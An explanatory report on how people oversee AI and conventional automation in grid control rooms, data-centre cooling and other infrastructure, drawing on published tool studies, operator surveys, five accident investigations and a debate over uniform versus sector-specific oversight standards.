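In the grid control rooms that companies have described publicly, AI mostly gives advice and people carry out the actions. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's transmission system, reviewed software that looks for better ways to route power by switching lines and splitting substations. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* draws on interviews with six suppliers and nine grid operators, and reports that such tools are partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission system operators.

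When a tool is described as "in operation", support staff usually run the simulations and then advise the operators. The tools have no link to the systems that operators use to monitor and control the grid, and suppliers have done little to adapt the tools' screens to control room work. The support engineer can stop a poor option before it reaches the operator, but may also discard a good one that the operator never learns about.

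NESO found evidence of savings of up to $100 million from basic tools. It expects full automation to save more, for an investment of £50–100 million over several years. But no tool it examined could handle overloads, voltage and stability together automatically, accurately and at scale, so someone has to check whatever the software leaves out.

### What GridOptions recommends

GridOptions, the decision-support tool at TenneT, has an unusually detailed public record, written mostly by TenneT employees. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with nine substations that operators can reconfigure. Land there is fairly cheap, so developers want to build many solar parks, and operators have to deal with unfamiliar power flows.

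The tool recommends a schedule for the next day: which substations to split, and when to split or rejoin them. The first version does not recommend changing the output of power stations. It prepares the schedules in four steps:

1. It takes the forecasts for the next day and calculates the power flows for every permitted arrangement of the nine substations, both with the grid intact and after the loss of each component.
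2. It keeps arrangements that stay within the limits for many hours at a stretch.
3. It combines them into schedules and scores each one on five aims: low flows on the intact grid, low flows after a failure, few switching times, few split substations, and small changes from one arrangement to the next. By varying the weight of each aim, it produces schedules with different trade-offs.
4. It groups similar schedules, selects 20 to 30, and checks them with the simulator that TenneT uses in its daily work.

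None of these steps uses machine learning, which Viebahn and colleagues mention only as a possible way to speed up the calculations. "AI" here means a systematic search through options. In one respect, that makes the tool easier to oversee than a trained model, because engineers can recalculate the flows for any schedule it proposes.

The first version operators received was simpler still. TenneT gave them a fixed shortlist of schedules, which the tool tested against each day's forecast, because calculating everything from scratch took too long and operators would have had to understand unfamiliar schedules every day. Engineers planned to update the list about once a month, after studying past days and going through new schedules with the operators.

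This moves much of the human checking to a time when nobody is in a hurry. The operator on shift still chooses the schedule, but only from those her colleagues have already examined, which combines limits set in advance with human control of each action. On an unusual day, however, the best schedule may not be on the list.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple schedules can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, and that the tool's proposals were significantly better than those operators often considered. If a line were forecast to carry 115% of its rating, a 10% cut would leave a small overload and a 20% cut would remove it. These results are the tool developers' calculations of what the schedules could achieve. The developers do not report how often operators adopted, changed or ignored a schedule.

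### How operators use it

The best available account of GridOptions in use is a master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025). Koster watched eight TenneT operators during the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, and spoke with four of them. Operators consulted GridOptions, one of many tools they used, to compare its options with their own judgement. Koster says the tool was at an early stage of development.

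When a line became congested, the operators narrowed their attention to that problem. Some watched only the bar charts of line loading on the central display, and information about longer-term issues hindered them. They went back to exploring other tools when the grid was calmer. Operators are therefore likely to pay the least attention to a planning tool during serious grid problems, however good its advice.

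One event that Koster recorded shows what an operator had to do without the tool's help:

- A line's loading rose to 110%. The operator prepared a backup plan and checked the forecast, which showed no congestion.
- At 120%, alarms sounded. He worked out two ways of rerouting the power and simulated both, but neither was good enough.
- Paying a power station to produce less would have taken too long, so he isolated a section of the grid. This removed the overload but left the grid unable to withstand the loss of another component.
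- He then arranged for two producers to cut their output, which provided a lasting solution.
- While waiting, he found the cause. A plant that had declared it would produce nothing was producing 70 MW.

GridOptions takes its data from the same forecasting software that missed this overload, so it had no congestion to solve. The operator coped because he could form his own options and test them against live data. If TenneT's operators came to rely on prepared schedules and lost that skill, neither they nor the tool could be relied on to handle an overload that the forecast missed. One working day of observation is too little to tell whether that is happening.

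### The 2026 study of human-AI teaming

GridOptions currently gives operators advice but takes no instructions from them. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) examines how operators might direct its search. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. Their decisions depended strongly on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast. Close to real time, the forecast is fairly certain but operators have little time to act, whereas a day ahead they have more time but the forecast is less certain.

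The researchers then wrote a scenario for each period, setting out step by step what the person and the software would perceive, decide and do.

| Period | What the operator would do | What the software would do |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | Restrict the search to one region and a few minutes, then choose a plan | Search quickly for a remedy |
| Later the same day | Fix part of a plan, then ask for further options that build on it | Search again, then warn if new forecasts make the plan less effective |
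| The next day | Compare conflicting forecasts and perhaps decide to wait | Test whether a plan for one forecast also works under another |

The real-time scenario allows up to five minutes for the search. In the earlier example of a line that tolerates 15 minutes of overload, the operator needs seven minutes for everything except choosing a remedy. With a five-minute search and one minute to compare the results, the total is 13 minutes. A second search and comparison would bring it to 19, so she would get only one attempt. If she had restricted the search to the wrong region, she would have no time to correct the mistake.

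The study produced a prototype screen, but the researchers do not report testing it with operators. Because staff shortages made it impractical to involve operators, Koster showed a closely related design to two TenneT specialists, for an hour each. The lead engineer for the optimisation tool liked the design but doubted that operators should steer the search at all. He thought the software should ideally do the job by itself once someone had set the right constraints. People within the team therefore disagreed about whether the operator should work alongside the software or set its limits and let it run by itself.

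Koster and colleagues also write that GridOptions reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance by presenting evidence for and against each option. That is a reasonable aim, but their study did not measure reliance, and the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed give little reason to assume that explanations are enough to achieve it.

### North American tools

*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* is Khuhro's account of a 2026 conference panel in Montreal that discussed AI at several North American organisations. Khuhro is a senior vice-president of OATI, which sells such software and organised the panel. The account presents three "deployments", but only one is clearly in production.

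OATI's software at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) helps staff review requests to take power stations and lines out of service, usually for maintenance. CAISO reviews these requests as reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. More than 700 new requests arrive each day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. The software analyses the next day's requests overnight, flags anomalies, answers questions about procedures and warns reviewers when critical outages raise new concerns. Some of its components are "autonomous" in the sense that they start an analysis without being asked. Khuhro writes that reviewers keep final authority and can always see the evidence behind a recommendation.

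The software processes more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, or about one a second. Before it was introduced, reviewers spent a combined total of roughly 40 hours a day, or about three and a half minutes per request. If they now spent 30 seconds on each, they would save about 34 hours a day but would hardly have time to check the evidence for a complicated request. The account does not include how long reviewers now spend or what share of recommendations they reject, so "final authority" could describe careful review or a quick glance.

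Someone at the panel asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. The answer was to compare the software with conventional methods and to keep people in the loop as a second line of defence. The human check works only if reviewers also examine requests the software did not flag, which is the work the software is supposed to save them.

The other systems are at earlier stages:

| System | Stage | What it can do |
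|---|---|---|
| CAISO's outage review | In production, according to its supplier | Analyse, answer questions and warn |
| Software agents at PNNL, the US government laboratory | Research design | Recommend an action and test it by simulation |
| "Control Room of the Future" from EPRI, the electricity research institute | Shared vision, with demonstrations | Suggest actions, while people keep manual control |
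| eGridGPT, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory | Research prototype, presented in 2024 | Suggest actions and test them on a simulated grid |

PNNL's researchers acknowledged that large language models may invent types of data or ignore instructions, so their design has the model call conventional power-flow software and run a contingency analysis on its own recommendation. eGridGPT takes a similar approach. A simulator is a useful check on the model's arithmetic and, unlike a human reviewer, does not get tired. But if the measurements are stale, both the model and the simulator will be wrong, so PNNL treats guaranteed data quality as essential.

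### From advice to direct control

Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known case of a company first taking advice from AI and later letting it control the equipment. The case is relevant to critical infrastructure because data centres rely on industrial equipment such as pumps, chillers and cooling towers, and overheating can shut down services that many people depend on.

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended cooling settings to data centre operators. The operators learned from it, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In August 2018, the companies announced that the software was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and selected the best combination that met its safety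 constraints.

The announcement described several safeguards:

- The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence.
- It checked the remaining actions against a list of constraints that the operators had written.
- The local control system checked each instruction again, against its own constraints, before carrying it out.
- Google confined the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings.
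- Operators could leave AI control at any time, and conventional automatic control then took over.

Requiring operators to approve every action in advance would have been impractical, because the software could act 288 times a day. At two minutes per approval, an operator would have spent more than nine hours a day on approvals. Google instead had its operators set the software's limits and let them take back control. It reported average energy savings of about 30%, up from 12% when the system started some months earlier, but did not disclose how often operators took back control.

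A grid company could copy Google's double check and narrow operating range, but the fallback is harder to copy. When a Google operator switches the AI off, conventional controls keep the building cool, though less efficiently. On most grids, an operator would have to search by hand for a way to relieve congestion, and she may already be busy with the problem that made her distrust the software.

Similar methods have since spread to other plants. In 2022, DeepMind and Google reported live trials on the cooling systems of two commercial sites, which used about 9% and 13% less energy than under their existing controls. In the same year, a learning system from Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, and the plant's owner later adopted it permanently. These results come from the companies involved, and they cover single processes with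 well-understood limits, which are much easier to constrain than a national grid.

The Nordic countries have automated a larger task, though with conventional optimisation instead of machine learning. Their grid operators buy reserve power to correct imbalances between generation and consumption, and staff used to activate most of it by telephone. A new balancing system can activate it automatically. The trading period has also shrunk from an hour to 15 minutes. One balancing engineer said everything had to be automated because staff could not repeat their manual work every 15 minutes.

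### What Nordic operators say

That engineer took part in research at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Svensson (2025) reports two studies in *Being in Control*. The first consisted of hour-long interviews with 18 people from the Nordic electricity industry and academia, whom Svensson found through existing contacts and their recommendations. Nine had worked as operators, and the others included human-factors specialists and a supplier. In the second, 15 control room staff at Nordic transmission system operators completed a questionnaire.

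| Statement in the questionnaire | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated tools will become more common | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| They will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| I am optimistic about their introduction | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Today's support tools improve my performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am satisfied with today's support tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |

The counts, converted from Svensson's percentages, are small. The companies do not disclose how many operators they employ, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, nine out of 15 would be consistent with anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths of all operators being optimistic.

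The written answers explain why respondents were optimistic about future tools but dissatisfied with present ones. They wanted automation because wind power had made the grid harder to balance and their work more stressful. But they complained that companies introduced buggy tools with little training, and that users had little influence on the design. One wrote that operators became frustrated when a complicated tool failed or gave a wrong answer just when they depended on it. Because this distrust is based on experience, fixing the tools would be a better response than a campaign to build trust.

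Checking is part of the workload. One analyst said that staff double-check everything and would prefer to calculate once and trust the result. Another respondent spent much of their time validating production and consumption forecasts and expected this work to increase with automation. A company may rely on these checks as a safeguard, but some of the people doing them consider them a waste of time, and they may be right about many of the checks.

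Interviewees were more pessimistic about skill. People from several parts of the industry expected operators to become passive observers and lose their knowledge of the plant, as Bainbridge predicted. One person from a transmission system operator worried about having to step in without support when something went wrong, in a role that no longer felt comfortable. A power system analyst wondered whether staff would stay practised in the manual fallback procedures once software did the work. Another respondent said that with more automation, operators mainly learned to fix bugs and work out what the algorithms were doing, and doubted that they wanted to learn this.

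Svensson recommends recurrent training and better feedback from automated systems. Both are sensible, but the studies recorded expectations and attitudes and did not test whether anyone could take over. How confident operators feel about their skills may not match how well they would perform. Several respondents were also describing a balancing system that had not started or had only just started.

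### Missing records of overrides

Companies rarely publish data on how operators respond to AI recommendations, which makes it hard to tell whether oversight works in practice. An override rate alone would also be hard to interpret. If operators accept 98% of a tool's recommendations, the tool may be excellent or the operators may have stopped checking.

A record without accidents is weaker evidence of effective human oversight than it seems. Suppose a tool recommends one schedule a day, 1% of its schedules are unsafe, and the operator approves every one without looking. An unsafe schedule causes a blackout only if a particular line fails that day, and the chance of that is 1%. The operator would approve three or four unsafe schedules a year, yet the chance of a blackout in any year would be under 4%. After ten years, the company would still have about a 70% chance of a clean record, which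 it could sincerely present as proof that human oversight works. These figures are illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to any system in which a bad decision does harm only when something else also fails.

Companies choose what to publish, which makes the problem worse. TenneT's staff wrote about a tool they were developing, OATI's executive about a product he sells, and Google about a success. A company that abandoned a tool because its operators ignored it has little reason to report this, although other companies would find it useful.

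A more informative record would keep each recommendation with the data behind it, the operator's decision and the time taken to make it. Engineers could then replay the case with later measurements to check whether a rejected schedule would have worked and whether an accepted one was safe. Viebahn and colleagues list part of this, testing schedules afterwards against real-time data, as a possible extension to GridOptions. They propose it because forecasts are usually flawed, but it would also let TenneT measure how well its operators judge the tool's advice.

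## What accident investigations show about intervention

Accident investigators can obtain records that companies rarely publish, such as logs and recorded telephone calls. They also interview the people on shift and work out what each person could have known at the time. The five accidents below involved conventional automation, such as alarm software, leak detection and automatic train control. None involved machine learning, so they provide direct evidence about how people supervise machines but only indirect evidence about AI.

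The supervisor's job carries over most directly to AI, because she has to notice that something is wrong, decide whether to believe the instruments and get somebody to act, whether the software follows fixed rules or uses a trained model. The faults carry over less well, because engineers traced them to causes such as a stalled alarm program, a faulty track circuit and old code on one server, whereas a trained model can give a wrong answer when nothing has broken. Such errors are harder to spot, so people who miss the simpler faults will probably struggle with AI too.

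### An hour without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of the United States and Ontario where an estimated 50 million people lived, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It started in Ohio, on the network of a company called FirstEnergy:

- **14:14:** The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working. The screens still displayed measurements, but no new alarms appeared, and nothing alerted the operators to the failure.
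- **15:05 to 15:41:** Three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rating.
- **15:42:** An operator told the computer support staff that something was seriously wrong with the system.
- **16:06:** Another major line disconnected because it was overloaded, and the failure spread too fast for anyone to stop it.
- **16:13:** The cascade was largely over.

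The operators had about an hour between the loss of the first of these lines and the start of the cascade. Later simulations suggested that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the cascade. The operators had the authority to disconnect customers but did not realise the grid was in danger.

A neighbouring company telephoned the operators at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and more calls followed. The operators found no matching alarms and gave the calls too little weight. Computer support staff knew that servers had failed and restarted one, but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again. The regional coordinator should have provided a second check, but its program for calculating the state of the grid was not working for most of the afternoon. An analyst had switched off its automatic runs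 to correct an error and forgotten to switch them on again.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) lists operator error among the final report's causes, along with line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, which supports voltage. "Operator error" is fair in that the operators received phone calls for an hour that didn't match their screens. But it is a poor guide to prevention, because better-trained operators would still have had no alarms.

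The task force recommended mandatory reliability standards and better training and certification for operators, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, and the first took effect in 2007. A more specific remedy came only in 2018, when a NERC standard called TOP-010 began requiring grid companies to have a monitor that notifies operators when their alarm software fails.

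AI tools need the same kind of monitor, because when a tool fails and stops issuing warnings, an operator could assume there is nothing to warn about.

### Minutes of warning and seconds of collapse

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to all of continental Spain and Portugal. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours.

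| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:07 | Power and voltage oscillated, swinging regularly up and down |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | A second period of oscillation followed |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rose quickly and some generators reduced their output |
| 12:32:57 | The first large loss of generation occurred |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids had collapsed |

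The first oscillation came about half an hour before the collapse, but the first large loss of generation came only 27 seconds before it. Digital Substation reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds, which is consistent with counting from 12:32. Nobody could have diagnosed the problem and arranged a remedy in either 27 or 90 seconds.

Spanish and French control rooms responded to the oscillations by reducing exports from Spain and connecting more lines. The oscillations died down, but these measures also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. This made a high-voltage problem more likely, and the operators' half hour of warning had been only about oscillations.

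ENTSO-E's final report (2026) attributes the 2025 Iberian blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, generator disconnections and uneven stabilisation capabilities. The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the experts considered the system's inability to control high voltage a "key" factor. Because many factors interacted, it is hard to identify a single decision that would have prevented the blackout.

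Limits set in advance did not stop the collapse either. Automatic relays disconnected customers as the frequency fell, as designed, but this response was meant for a shortage of generation. The collapse had begun with high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines.

In June 2025, Spain's regulator approved new rules that let wind and solar plants take a more active part in voltage control. The change was already under discussion before the blackout, so it was not purely a response to it. ENTSO-E's recommendations are not binding.

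The main concern with AI is that it may recommend an action that fixes one problem and causes another. An operator approving advice from the route-switching tools that NESO reviewed may have to check its effect on voltage herself. In Spain, that side effect mattered most.

### Seventeen hours of misread alarms

The most troubling case for human judgement is one in which staff had plenty of time. On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. Staff in the company's control centre in Edmonton, about 2,500 kilometres away, took more than 17 hours to realise it had ruptured. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what they saw and decided.

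| Michigan time | What happened | How staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| 17:58 | The pipe ruptured and three alarms appeared almost at once; a severe leak alarm followed within five minutes | Blamed a gap of vapour in the oil, caused by the shutdown |
| 04:04 to 05:03 | The first restart produced repeated leak alarms | Kept pumping to fill the supposed gap, then stopped |
| 07:20 to 07:52 | The second restart produced more leak alarms | Kept the same explanation, then stopped |
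| 10:16 | A shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to look | The manager thought it unnecessary and agreed to another restart |
| 11:17 | A gas utility worker telephoned to report oil in a creek | Closed the valves on either side of the rupture by 11:18 |

Staff closed the valves in about a minute once they understood the problem. Detecting and diagnosing it took almost all of the 17 hours, so faster valves would have made little difference.

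The pipeline was also already in its safe state, shut down for a planned ten hours. Staff then restarted it twice without finding out why the alarms had sounded. NTSB estimates that the restarts released 81% of the 843,444 gallons spilled, so the spill would have been about 160,000 gallons if staff had left the line shut.

#### How the wrong explanation survived

The leak detection software worked, but people dismissed its warnings. An analyst who judged whether leak alarms were valid attributed the warnings to vapour, which often caused such alarms when a pipeline started or stopped. Most of the staff had never experienced a rupture. The staff trusted the software too little, so automation bias was not the problem.

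Some evidence counted against the vapour theory. Gaps of vapour usually form where the ground rises or falls, but the land around the pump station was fairly flat. During the first restart, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after nearly an hour the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons. The operator wondered aloud whether he had a leak, and after the second restart he said, "Something about this feels wrong."

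The operator had the authority to stop the flow without fear of punishment. Company procedure required a shutdown if staff could not close a vapour gap within ten minutes, yet the first restart lasted almost an hour. One reason was a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the pipe. Another was that the operator, the shift leads and the on-call supervisor all deferred to the analyst, who had judged the alarm and proposed pumping harder. The NTSB concludes that the analyst had in effect become the team's leader.

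Agreement among several people is a weak check if they all depend on one person's diagnosis. The supervisor approved the second restart beforehand, but this did not help because he relied on the same explanation as everyone else and lacked the technical knowledge to question it.

People outside the control centre had independent evidence of the rupture. Residents had been reporting a strong smell to the local emergency number since 21:25. Firefighters searched for a gas leak, found nothing and left. Dispatchers told later callers that a crew had already investigated. The next morning, the regional manager cited the lack of telephone calls as a reason to doubt that the pipe had ruptured.

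The NTSB found that the company had trained its operators individually, and recommended that the regulator require team training. The regulator did so in 2017, for controllers and the colleagues they work with. Its later 30-minute limit on closing valves starts when the rupture is identified, which took about 17 hours in this accident.

### Forty-five minutes of unwanted trades

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million because of a software error on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission order that settled the case, describes the failure. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

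In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to market but missed the eighth, and no colleague checked the work. The eighth server still held an old program that the new type of order could activate. That program had originally stopped when a customer's order was complete, but a change in 2005 had disabled the count it used to tell when to stop. When the market opened at 9:30, the server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.

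Staff could have found the problem almost an hour and a half before it caused any harm. From 8:01, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the old program in an error message. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff quickly saw a large position building up in one account. The monitoring tool they were watching issued no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not tell where the trades were coming from.

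The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. After 45 minutes, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. At the average rate, the position would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic stop at that limit would have halted orders far sooner than even the fastest trader could.

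Human intervention also made the failure worse. While the system was still trading, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program on those servers too. They had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They should have stopped the orders before diagnosing the fault, though experts naturally look for the cause first.

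The rule that Knight broke was already in force, but it did not ensure that the firm had a working control. The SEC had adopted it in 2010, and the $12 million settlement was the agency's first enforcement action under the rule, according to SEC (2013). In 2014 the SEC adopted further testing and incident response requirements for exchanges and other central market systems, but these generally do not cover brokers like Knight.

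### A train missing from the display

In the Washington Metro collision of 22 June 2009, the moving train was under automatic control, with an operator in the cab to monitor it. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) found that a track circuit had failed to detect a stopped train, and the control system then allowed the following train to accelerate into it. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train.

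The following train had stopped briefly, and a passenger recalled the operator announcing that there was another train ahead. At 4:57:20 p.m. the system began sending the train a speed command of 55 mph again. When the train began to move, the operator had good reason to think the line ahead had cleared, as it normally would have. The collision cut the power 48 seconds after the speed command resumed. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed, so she had apparently tried to stop.

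The operator of the stopped train had no useful warning either. His display showed a permitted speed of zero, which was both the system's fail-safe response to a missing signal and its normal instruction when another train was close ahead. There was a train at the next station, so he assumed he was waiting for it. Stopping is usually safe for a train, but it was dangerous for this one because the system could not detect it.

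The control centre's software produced about 3,000 alarms a week for track circuits that seemed to have missed a train, and about 5,000 for circuits that seemed to report a train that wasn't there. That is almost 50 an hour across the network. Most came from about 100 unreliable circuits. The system automatically acknowledged minor alarms after 60 seconds. If every sign of a train disappeared for 30 seconds, the software deleted the train from the display without an alarm. This cleared false images and made the screen easier to read on ordinary days, but it could also remove a real train from view.

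Live supervision had very little chance of working, because controllers could not change the safety system's speed commands and would have had to notice the missing train, understand what had happened and reach the operator by radio within seconds. Engineers had much longer, since crews had replaced part of the track circuit five days earlier. The NTSB concluded that an improved test would have revealed the fault. Metrorail had developed that test after two near-collisions in 2005, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew about it.

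After the accident, Metrorail switched all its trains to manual driving. This probably kept operators more attentive, but they still relied on the same system for the maximum safe speed. Metrorail began returning trains to automatic operation in December 2024. NTSB had also criticised the lack of federal authority over metro safety, and Congress granted that authority in 2012.

### The five cases compared

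| Case | Time available | Information | Authority | Means to intervene | Rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2003 blackout** | About an hour before the cascade | Alarms silent; telephone calls contradicted the screens | Operators could disconnect customers | Available but not used | Mandatory grid standards; later, monitoring of alarm software |
| **Iberia, 2025** | About 30 minutes from the first oscillation; 27 seconds from the first large loss | Oscillations visible; their link to high voltage much less so | Operators could change flows and voltage settings | Worked against oscillations but raised voltage | New Spanish voltage rules, already under discussion |
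| **Enbridge, 2010** | More than 17 hours | Correct alarms, misread | Operator could stop the flow but deferred to an analyst | Valves closed within about a minute | Team training; valve deadlines on some newer pipelines |
| **Knight, 2012** | About 90 minutes before trading, then 45 minutes of losses | Unread e-mails; no limit on the monitoring screen | No guidance on when to disconnect | Could disconnect, but no automatic stop at the limit | Existing rule enforced; new rules for exchanges |
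| **Washington Metro, 2009** | Five days to find the fault; 48 seconds once the train moved off | Stopped train undetected; many false alarms | Operator could brake; controllers could not change safety speeds | Emergency brake, used too late | Federal safety oversight of metros |

Official reports describe authority less precisely than time. A log records when somebody closed a valve, but not whether an operator felt able to contradict a colleague, so the authority column relies more on interviews and interpretation.

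### Ample time and wrong explanations

The Enbridge case shows that slow processes are not always safe to leave to human judgement, so the time test is not enough on its own. Staff had more than a thousand times as long as they needed to close the valves, but they used some of that time to pump more oil into a broken pipe.

Extra time helps only if new information arrives or someone reconsiders the old information. At Enbridge, an operator on the third shift looked back through the data, noticed the large pressure drop at the time of the rupture and reported it by 8:46. This prompted the question about sending someone to look, but the manager's answer let the mistake continue for another hour. A long delay gives a company more chances to correct an error, but each shift can also pass the wrong explanation to the next.

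Slow processes therefore need rules that force a fresh diagnosis. A pipeline company could require staff to keep a line shut after a severe leak alarm until someone has inspected it or reconciled the volumes entering and leaving it. False alarms would make this rule expensive, but cleaning up after the missed rupture in Michigan had cost more than $767 million by 2012. Suppose only one such alarm in 1,000 signalled a rupture on that scale, and inspecting the line prevented only a tenth of the cost. Inspection would still be worth about $77,000 per alarm, probably much more than the cost of sending someone.

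Such a rule has to be hard to waive. Enbridge already had a ten-minute limit, but staff overrode it because they were confident in an explanation they should have questioned when the limit was reached.

### Where AI could help or repeat the mistake

Software could have caught several of these errors. It could have read every e-mail and compared the oil entering the pipeline with the oil leaving it. Much of this checking doesn't require AI. The SEC suggested that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its system with those that entered it, which takes only arithmetic.

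AI that sorts alarms could easily repeat Enbridge's mistake. If one leak alarm in 1,000 is caused by a rupture, a model that labels every alarm "vapour" is 99.9% accurate and misses every rupture. Developers can penalise missed ruptures more heavily during training, but they will have few real ruptures to train the model on. If they train it on staff's past decisions, it may also learn to dismiss the alarms that staff wrongly dismissed.

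An AI assistant that explains alarms would have much the same role as Enbridge's analyst. Operators might defer to it because it seems to understand the system better than they do, and a fluent explanation could make them less likely to look for another. The assistant would be safer if it also listed the evidence against its explanation, such as flat ground or missing oil. Operators would still need information that does not come through the assistant, such as a report from a worker at the site.

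### What accident reports leave out

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. The alarms that plainly indicate a rupture in the Enbridge report looked that night like many earlier alarms that had proved harmless. Nobody has counted how often operators have said that something felt wrong and been mistaken, so it is impossible to tell how much weight this operator's colleagues should have given his remark.

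Five cases are also too few to estimate how often human oversight fails, though they can prove that a particular safeguard is fallible. These accidents are among the best documented because they were severe, and severe accidents usually involve several failures at once. The investigators also had different purposes: the NTSB looks for causes and recommends changes, whereas the SEC was establishing breaches of a rule, so its order concentrates on the controls that Knight should have had.

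The largest gap in accident investigations is that they leave out the failures people prevented. Suppose one control room faces 1,000 developing faults and its operators stop 990 of them, while another faces 20 and its operators stop ten. Both have ten accidents, although operators in the first stopped 99% of the faults and those in the second stopped only half. Accident reports alone would make the two look equally good at oversight. To tell them apart, companies would have to record near misses as carefully as accidents.

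## The arguments for one standard and for many

A uniform standard would set the same oversight requirements for AI in every sector, whereas sector-specific standards would come from each industry, usually through its own regulator. The accidents give some support to both approaches. Staff in very different control rooms dismissed evidence that contradicted their own explanation, so one set of rules might help them all. But the pipeline company only had to leave its line shut, and a grid operator has no equivalent option. The EU AI Act combines the two approaches, and part of the debate over amending it in 2025 and 2026 was about how much to leave to each sector.

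### Reasons for a uniform standard

Supporters of a single standard can argue that overseers fail for the same human reasons in every industry. A grid operator, a train dispatcher and a trader can all accept bad advice or lose skills they no longer practise. If every regulator writes its own rules on automation bias, most will repeat one another's work and some will do it badly. EU legislators accepted much of this reasoning when they wrote one oversight article for uses as different as hiring and electricity supply.

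However, people with the same weakness may need different remedies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) notes that overseeing autonomous vehicles may require staying vigilant for long periods, while overseeing hiring or credit scoring may require training in ethical reasoning. A uniform standard could sensibly require every company to measure how often its overseers accept bad advice and reject good advice, but it couldn't prescribe one training course for all.

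Suppliers have a more practical reason to want a single standard. A supplier might sell the same alarm-sorting software to a grid company, a railway and a water works, and under separate standards it could have to prove three times that the same feature complies. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations, most of them companies that build AI, and found that their difficulties with the AI Act's planned standards were much the same across sectors. One medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000.

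An illustrative calculation shows who would gain. Suppose a separate standard costs a supplier €200,000 in each sector, while a common standard costs €200,000 once plus €50,000 for each sector's additions:

| Supplier sells to | Separate standards | Common standard with additions |
|---|---|---|
| One sector | €200,000 | €250,000 |
| Four sectors | €800,000 | €400,000 |

A specialist that sells only to grid companies would pay slightly more under the common standard. Large suppliers that sell in many markets would save the most, and they also have the most influence over its wording. According to Kilian and colleagues, large enterprises dominate the standards committees, and US technology and consulting companies are often most of the participants. Separate committees for each sector might give control room staff more influence, but small companies that can't afford to attend one committee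 would struggle to attend several.

Infrastructures also depend on one another. Suppose a water company plans to phone an operator at home if its dosing software fails. If a blackout caused the failure, the mobile network may stop working too once the batteries at its masts run out. A regulator that deals only with water may never notice that the plan depends on electricity.

Identical rules for water and electricity would not reveal that fallback plans in both sectors rely on the same outside service, unless the rules required companies to compare their plans. A short common rule could require every fallback plan to list the outside services it relies on and leave the other rules to sector regulators. Some calls for unified standards do not require one standard for every sector. *Unified by Design*, an article on smart grids in the United States, argues that utilities need unified oversight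 and security standards for AI agents, but a standard for the electricity sector alone could provide these.

The argument about weak regulators is the hardest for supporters of sector standards to answer. Rules for water operators don't address AI, and US state utility commissions have issued no formal guidance on its use in operations. A uniform standard could cover such sectors before their own regulators act. It may also affect companies that it doesn't bind, since Kilian and colleagues describe some that plan to comply voluntarily in case their customers have to. But somebody still has to enforce the standard, and a regulator too small to write rules on AI may not be able to inspect its use either.

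### Reasons for sector standards

A uniform standard cannot set one time limit that suits both share trading and water treatment. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that general standards cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector, because tolerance for error and delay depends on each sector's risks, laws and public expectations.

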